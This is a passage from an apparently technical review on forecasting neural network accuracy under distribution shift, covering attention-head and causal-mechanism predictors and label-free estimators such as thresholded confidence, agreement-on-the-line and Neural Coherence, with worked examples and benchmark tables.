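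Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give earlier tokens. In the string `())(`, the third position violates the nesting rule because the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its weights at the end of the string separate violating positions from the others in at least 80% of the source strings that contain both kinds.

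Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most target strings. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so lacking one is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave than having one.

The forecast was weaker for 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but one that simply moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". Fifty-nine models had an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary, and 76% of these mostly used the right rule, compared with about 67% of all 79 models (calculated from the reported figures). Predicting the right rule only for models with the head would therefore be correct about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for predicting it for every model.

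For the parentheses, Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other predictors. One uses only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay), and the other uses five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, that are not specific to nesting. The table gives the AUROC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
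|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Training settings were the best predictor when other models with the same settings were available, but were close to useless otherwise. The internal measures kept much of their value with new settings. The general statistics predicted as well as the heads, so understanding the pattern did not improve accuracy. It did allow a forecast based on an idea about the task, whereas combining the general statistics required a classifier fitted to models whose behaviour on target strings was already known.

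### Patterns that predict a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues then forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, models should follow it less often after this change. That happened in models whose heads always favour violating positions. But most of the models with hierarchical heads have another type, which favours violating or non-violating positions depending on the end of the string. Models in which this type was active on target strings followed the nesting rule *more* often after the change. The attention pattern therefore predicts that these models will follow the rule, even though it interferes with their doing so. In the question task, removing the predictive heads had almost no effect.

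This is hard to reconcile with the view of Huang and colleagues that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. But the two forecasts have different requirements. Predicting which of one model's answers are wrong requires a feature that varies with those answers, and a variable that causes them is a natural candidate. Any pattern that training tends to produce along with a rule is enough to predict which of many models learned it.

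The experiment also suggests that causal tests using only source data can miss parts of the network that matter a great deal on other prompts. Spreading attention evenly lowered source accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on target strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24).

### The cost of finding a mechanism

To use causal methods, researchers must propose a mechanism for each task and then find where the model carries it out. Campos and colleagues report that each set of directions took several GPU hours, so they searched only some of the layers. Simulation also requires an extra model run for every recipient, and Huang and colleagues left out a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power. Value probing avoids the extra runs but was unreliable, with an AUROC of only 0.603 for cities even on source prompts.

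A successful swap doesn't guarantee a useful forecast either. Huang and colleagues found that AUROC on source prompts tended to rise with interchange intervention accuracy, but this trend disappeared when that accuracy was near 1. In some layers of gpt-oss, over 90% of swaps worked, yet value probing scored 0.52 to 0.58 in a new programming language, no better than with random directions.

Training a probe on more varied data may be an easier way to make it robust. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes for true and false statements that scored above 0.95 on their own kind of data. One of them scored 0.28 on another kind, meaning it usually ranked a false statement above a true one. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. This approach needs labels from every kind of data, but it doesn't require a theory of how the model works.

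### More than one mechanism can fit

A network may not even have a single mechanism to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check every part, and they found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

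Larger models show a similar ambiguity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that, when replaced, could shift the answer to the intermediate step, and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Across three language models, the full group shifted the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each shift it alone. The groups had much weaker effects on other questions, so a mechanism found for one question may be a poor guide to the next.

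Uniqueness is even harder to get if the search goes beyond linear directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that any algorithm can then be matched to any network under mild conditions, and that swaps worked almost perfectly even in networks with random, untrained weights. Huang and colleagues use linear directions, which rules out the most flexible matches but may still leave more than one.

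Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict well. However, two mechanisms can agree on every source prompt and disagree on a changed one. Lee and colleagues count this ambiguity among the reasons why causal interpretations often fail under distribution shift. Researchers cannot tell from source data which forecast to trust, so they need labels for at least some of the changed prompts to choose between them.

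## Estimating accuracy on new data that have no labels

A deployed network usually receives new inputs long before anyone labels them. Running the network on these inputs gives information that source data cannot. Researchers estimate accuracy on them mainly from how confident the network is, where its representations lie, and how often it gives the same answers as other networks.

Every estimate of accuracy on unlabelled data needs an assumption about the labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

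### Counting the confident answers

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence in its answer. The simplest estimate of accuracy is average confidence, which is often too high because networks tend to be overconfident. Garg and colleagues instead estimate accuracy as the share of answers with confidence above a threshold. They choose the threshold so that this share equals the accuracy on labelled source data, then apply the same threshold to the unlabelled target data.

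The invented network below classifies eight of ten source images correctly.

| Images | Confidence in each answer | Average | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.86 | 8 |
| Target | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45 | 0.73 | 6 |

Eight of the ten source answers are above a threshold of 0.7, which matches the source accuracy of 80%. Six of the ten target answers are above it, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%. Averaging the confidence of the target answers would give an estimate of 73%.

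The estimate is exact whenever as many wrong answers fall above the threshold as right answers fall below it, because the two kinds of mistake cancel. The threshold therefore doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. If one of the six confident target answers is wrong and one of the other four is right, the true accuracy is still 60%.

Overconfidence does no harm if it is the same on source and target data, because it raises the threshold too. The method fails when the network is more overconfident on the target data. If four of the six confident answers are wrong and one of the other four is right, the true accuracy is 30%, but the estimate is still 60%. This can happen when a network has learned a shortcut. Yu, Li and colleagues report in *ODP-Bench* (2025) that classifiers trained mostly on photographs of blond women and dark-haired men tend to label blond men "not blond"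 with high confidence.

Garg and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, the estimate stays correct however often the shortcut fails in the target data. In this model, a misleading shortcut conflicts with the reliable feature, which lowers the network's confidence in many of the affected answers. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same distribution within each class. If that feature covers a narrower range in the target data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

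The table shows average errors in percentage points for DenseNet-121, an image classifier. Garg and colleagues first adjusted its confidence to fit the source data. They then based the threshold on the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the highest probability.

| Target data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.89 | 2.85 |
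| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.91 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.51 | 4.89 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 18.26 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so that a network can be trained on some kinds of animal or object within a class and tested on others. Thresholding was more accurate than averaging in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. The networks apparently made many confident but wrong predictions on the unfamiliar kinds.

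### Distance from the source images

Accuracy usually falls as target images become less like the training images, so the distance between the two sets of representations could serve as a forecast. Deng and Zheng test this idea in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* They use the Fréchet distance, which compares the means **μ** and covariance matrices **Σ** of two clouds of points:

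‖**μ**₁ − **μ**₂‖² + Tr(**Σ**₁ + **Σ**₂ − 2(**Σ**₁**Σ**₂)^½).

For a single activation, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the source images, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 on the target images, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

To turn a distance into an accuracy, Deng and Zheng made artificial test sets. They cut the objects out of labelled held-out images, put them on random backgrounds, and applied changes such as rotation or altered brightness. The objects keep their labels, so the accuracy on each set is known. They used 1,000 sets of photographs and 2,000 sets of digits to fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the mean and a condensed version of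 the covariance matrix.

The table shows results on real test sets, in per cent. The last column is the share of answers with confidence above 0.7, a threshold set without using source accuracy.

| Test set | True accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
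| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The line fails on Caltech because Caltech's photographs are far from the training images but easy to classify. They show clear objects on plain backgrounds, while the training images are cluttered. The neural network did better, perhaps because some artificial test sets also had simple backgrounds.

The fixed threshold did best overall on the three sets of photographs but did badly on digits. Raising it to 0.9 increased the typical error on photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 points, and nobody can find the best value without target labels. Garg and colleagues later removed this arbitrary choice by setting the threshold from source accuracy.

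Deng and Zheng tested their method on only five real test sets, and it depends on the artificial sets covering the kinds of change that occur in practice. They point out that their system would still output an accuracy, though a meaningless one, for a test set with entirely different classes.

Even among corrupted images, a network's accuracy can differ greatly between two sets that are equally far from the training images. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested one ResNet-50 on many corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Two versions had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training images (223.36 and 224.04), but the network's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other.

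A related approach counts how many target images have representations close to those of the training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested it with 50 networks on four sets of radar images. The count correlated significantly with accuracy on only one set, and that correlation was weak (0.30 to 0.36).

### Separation between predicted classes

Xie and colleagues measure how far apart the network places its predicted classes. They group the target images by the network's own answers and compute the centre of each group. With *m*ⱼ images in group *j*, *k* classes, group centres **μ**ⱼ and overall centre **μ**, their dispersion score is

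log(Σ *m*ⱼ‖**μ**ⱼ − **μ**‖² / (*k* − 1)).

Suppose a layer has one activation, with values of 1 and 3 for two images the network classifies as cats and 7 and 9 for two it classifies as dogs. The group centres are 2 and 8 and the overall centre is 5, so the score is log(2 × 9 + 2 × 9) = 3.6. If blurring the images changes the values to 3, 5, 5 and 7, the group centres become 4 and 6 and the score falls to log 4 = 1.4.

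For a single network tested on different corruptions, the score follows accuracy closely. Xie and colleagues report an average *R*² of 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, compared with 0.93 and 0.69 for thresholded confidence. Accuracy was largely unrelated to how tightly each group clusters around its own centre, although tight clusters might seem a sign of a good representation.

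These results show that the score can predict which corruptions will hurt a given network most, but not that it can identify the best of several networks. Multiplying the layer's activations by 10 raises the score by log 100, or about 4.6, even though it need not change any of the network's predictions. Networks with different architectures may have activations on very different scales, so comparing their scores is risky.

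### Agreement between networks

The last approach starts from a regularity called accuracy on the line. When researchers plot many networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. They could use this line to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. But *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that fitting the line requires labelled target data.

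Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Whenever target accuracy plotted against source accuracy lay on a line, agreement on target data plotted against agreement on source data also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

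The fit is better after a probit transformation, which replaces each percentage with the value that has that share of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with a source accuracy of 97.7%, this line gives 0.870 × 2 − 0.239 = 1.50, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 93.3%. The line through the true accuracies (slope 0.834, intercept −0.228) gives 1.44, or 92.5%, so the two estimates differ by 0.8 percentage points.

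Baek and colleagues also propose a more elaborate version that uses the agreement between the network being assessed and each of the others. It needs at least three networks, but they can be checkpoints from a single training run. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of thresholded confidence. The last column shows how well a line fits the agreement data.

| Target data | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | *R*² of the agreement line |
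|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected images) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 0.995 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.95 | 12.12 | 0.424 |

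In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement lies on a line. Baek and colleagues emphasise that a user can see this for agreement without labels and so know to distrust the estimate, whereas the other methods provide no such check.

Even when the lines fit well, the accuracy estimate can be wrong. If a company moves refunds from Sales to Billing, the networks that forward its emails will agree exactly as often as before, but their accuracy will fall sharply. The match between the agreement and accuracy lines is an empirical pattern that Baek and colleagues found only in neural networks. In other models, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, the agreement line has a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line.

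The agreement line is also less useful for ranking networks than for estimating their accuracy. The simple version applies the line to each network's source accuracy, so if the line slopes upwards, the resulting estimates rank the networks exactly as source accuracy does.

### When the line fails

On the tissue images, networks with similar source accuracy have widely varying target accuracy, which is the mildest kind of failure. The correlation between source and target accuracy can also become negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this.

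For example, a network that memorises a mislabelled photograph of a cat has to recognise it by some irrelevant detail, such as the texture of the carpet. This does little harm while carpets look as they did in training, but if they change, the network can misclassify other images. Sanyal and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that noise and irrelevant features can force a large error on the target data. They also find that shortcuts can have the same effect.

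The choice of training data matters too. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) trained networks on different combinations of five image datasets and compared their source accuracy with their accuracy on each target. The correlation was positive for some targets, negative for others and absent for the rest. This result and the networks trained on CIFAR-10 that transferred worse the more accurate they were show that the line depends on both the shift and the group of networks.

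### A comparison on 29 datasets

Most of these methods did well in the experiments that introduced them, often on corrupted images. Yu and colleagues' *ODP-Bench* tests ten of them on the same 1,444 trained networks and 29 target datasets. The datasets include corrupted images, drawings instead of photographs, images with new backgrounds, images from new camera locations or other hospitals, and two collections of online text. For each dataset, *ODP-Bench* reports the Spearman correlation between a method's scores and the true accuracies of networks with different architectures or starting weights.

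Three of the datasets test models on a subpopulation for which a shortcut fails, such as blond men or waterbirds photographed on land. The table averages the reported correlations for four methods and for all ten methods together.

| Method | Corruptions (4 datasets) | Other shifts (22) | Subpopulations (3) | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
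| Optimal transport with a threshold | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.85 | 0.59 |
| Dispersion of representations | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| All ten methods | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

The best current methods work on some natural shifts, so Yu and colleagues are too harsh on them in concluding that current methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNetV2 and 0.98 on microscope images from new experimental batches, both higher than on any corrupted dataset. But its correlation was only 0.30 on tissue images from other hospitals, where the correlation for agreement was −0.64. No method exceeded 0.7 on either of the two wildlife-camera datasets. Success on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a different shift.

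The dispersion score, which uses representations, did worse than thresholded confidence on 22 of the 29 datasets. Its correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10-C but 0.27 on the small version of ImageNet, where Xie and colleagues had found an almost perfect fit for single networks. Differences in scale between architectures may explain part of this drop. Yu and colleagues also used only the most severe corruptions for this dataset.

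Dispersion beat thresholded confidence on all three subpopulation datasets. This would be valuable if it held up, since confidence is least trustworthy on such datasets. However, each dataset has only 30 networks, with five random seeds for each of six combinations of architecture and starting weights. The group of blond men contains only 180 images, so the true accuracies for that group are uncertain by several points. On the task of detecting toxic online comments, the correlation for dispersion was −0.85.

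Optimal transport measures how much probability would have to move between classes to turn the network's mix of predicted classes on the target data into the mix of true classes in the source data. This works if the mix of classes stays about the same. It fails when the target data contain only blond men, because they all belong to the class "blond". A network that classifies more of them correctly has predictions further from the source mix, so it gets a worse score.

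A fixed reference can help when the classes keep their proportions. In tests on radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports errors mostly below 10 points for a similar method. These errors did not clearly grow as the mix of predicted classes moved away from that of the training data, whereas average confidence was more sensitive to this change.

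*ODP-Bench* does not include source accuracy among its ten methods, so it is hard to tell how much any of them improves on it. Source accuracy would probably have been a strong baseline, because agreement did about as well as thresholded confidence, and the simple version of agreement ranks networks by source accuracy alone.

A measure can also have a high correlation overall but order its top-ranked networks poorly. Yu and colleagues examined one case in which thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.95 over all the networks but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest.

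### Choosing a checkpoint with five unlabelled images

Guiroy and colleagues use unlabelled images for the narrower task of deciding how long to train. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the source data, but accuracy on the target data may have peaked earlier. Their method, Neural Coherence, uses the activations of every layer to estimate when this peak occurred.

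At each checkpoint, the method summarises a layer's activations by four averages, such as their mean and their mean square, separately for source and target images. It then checks when the two series stop moving together. In this invented example, both series rise until epoch 3, when the target series starts to fall.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
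| Target images | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For each possible stopping point, the method calculates the correlation between the series before that point and subtracts their correlation after it, weighting each by its share of the training time. The result is 2/5 × 1 − 3/5 × (−1) = 1 for epoch 3, the highest possible value, and 0.78 for epoch 4. In a deep network, the method calculates a stopping point for each layer and averages them, giving more weight to layers where the series diverge strongly.

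The main test used ConvNeXt-Large, an image classifier with about 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet. Neural Coherence used five unlabelled images from each target. The table gives the accuracy on each target in per cent, measured with a linear probe for the last four.

| Target | Best checkpoint | Highest source accuracy | Neural Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 37.72 | 35.75 | 36.34 |
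| Art and other renditions | 35.32 | 34.08 | 34.32 |
| Images chosen to be difficult | 14.58 | 14.58 | 14.45 |
| ObjectNet | 36.55 | 36.55 | 36.51 |
| Food | 44.45 | 41.72 | 43.80 |
| Wild species | 21.40 | 19.46 | 21.13 |
| Plants | 35.08 | 35.08 | 35.08 |
| Satellite images | 74.87 | 74.87 | 74.53 |

Neural Coherence reduced average regret from 1.0 points to 0.5. It helped most on food and wild species, and lost at most 0.34 points where source accuracy already picked the best checkpoint. Those cases matter because a method that simply stopped early would do badly on them. Neural Coherence also did better on average in tests with small networks, where it closed 48% of the gap between the checkpoint chosen by source accuracy and the best one.

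The trials with the large network drew different target images but used the same series of checkpoints, so their small error margins do not include variation between training runs. The method also assumes that target accuracy peaks no later than source accuracy, and it does not estimate accuracy.

Guiroy and colleagues report that Neural Coherence chose better checkpoints with one unlabelled image than a baseline did with 20 labelled ones. The baseline tests every checkpoint on the 20 images and takes the most accurate. With 20 images, measured accuracy moves in steps of five points, and many of the checkpoints probably differ by less than that, so the choice between them is largely chance. Neural Coherence also uses the full set of held-out source images and the trend over the whole of training. The result shows that 20 labels alone are a poor way to choose between similar checkpoints, but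 a baseline that combined them with source accuracy would be a fairer comparison.

### How many labelled examples would do as well?

One can express the error of a label-free estimate as the number of labelled examples that would give the same error. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, testing it on *n* random labelled examples gives an average error of about 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting this equal to a reported error *e* and solving for *n* gives

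*n* = 0.637 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*².

For CIFAR-10 with fog, the agreement method had an error of 1.45 points, the lowest of the methods that Baek and colleagues compared. If the true accuracy is 80%, *n* is 0.637 × 0.16/0.0145², or about 485. It would be about 273 at 90% and 727 at 60%. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts, assuming a true accuracy of 80%.

| Target data | Method | Average error (points) | Equivalent labelled examples |
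|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | Thresholded confidence | 0.80 | 1,590 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | Agreement | 1.45 | 485 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Agreement | 3.93 | 66 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | Agreement | 5.47 | 34 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | Thresholded confidence | 11.39 | 8 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | Thresholded confidence | 18.26 | 3 or 4 |

The best label-free estimates are thus about as accurate as estimates from hundreds of labels or more on mild shifts, but from only a handful on severe ones. Adding labels also reduces the error at a known rate. Adding unlabelled images makes the label-free estimate more stable but does not remove an error caused by misplaced confidence.

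Label-free methods are more useful when there are many target datasets. A developer can score any number of networks on the same data with one labelled test set, but would need 97,000 labels to have 485 for each of 200 hospitals. Label-free estimates take almost no work per hospital and could help the developer decide which hospitals' data to label first.

Someone with a new shift can't tell which row of the table applies, because researchers needed target labels to measure the errors in it. A small labelled sample can at least reveal the largest errors. With 50 random labelled images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so a label-free estimate that was off by 18 points would usually be noticeable.
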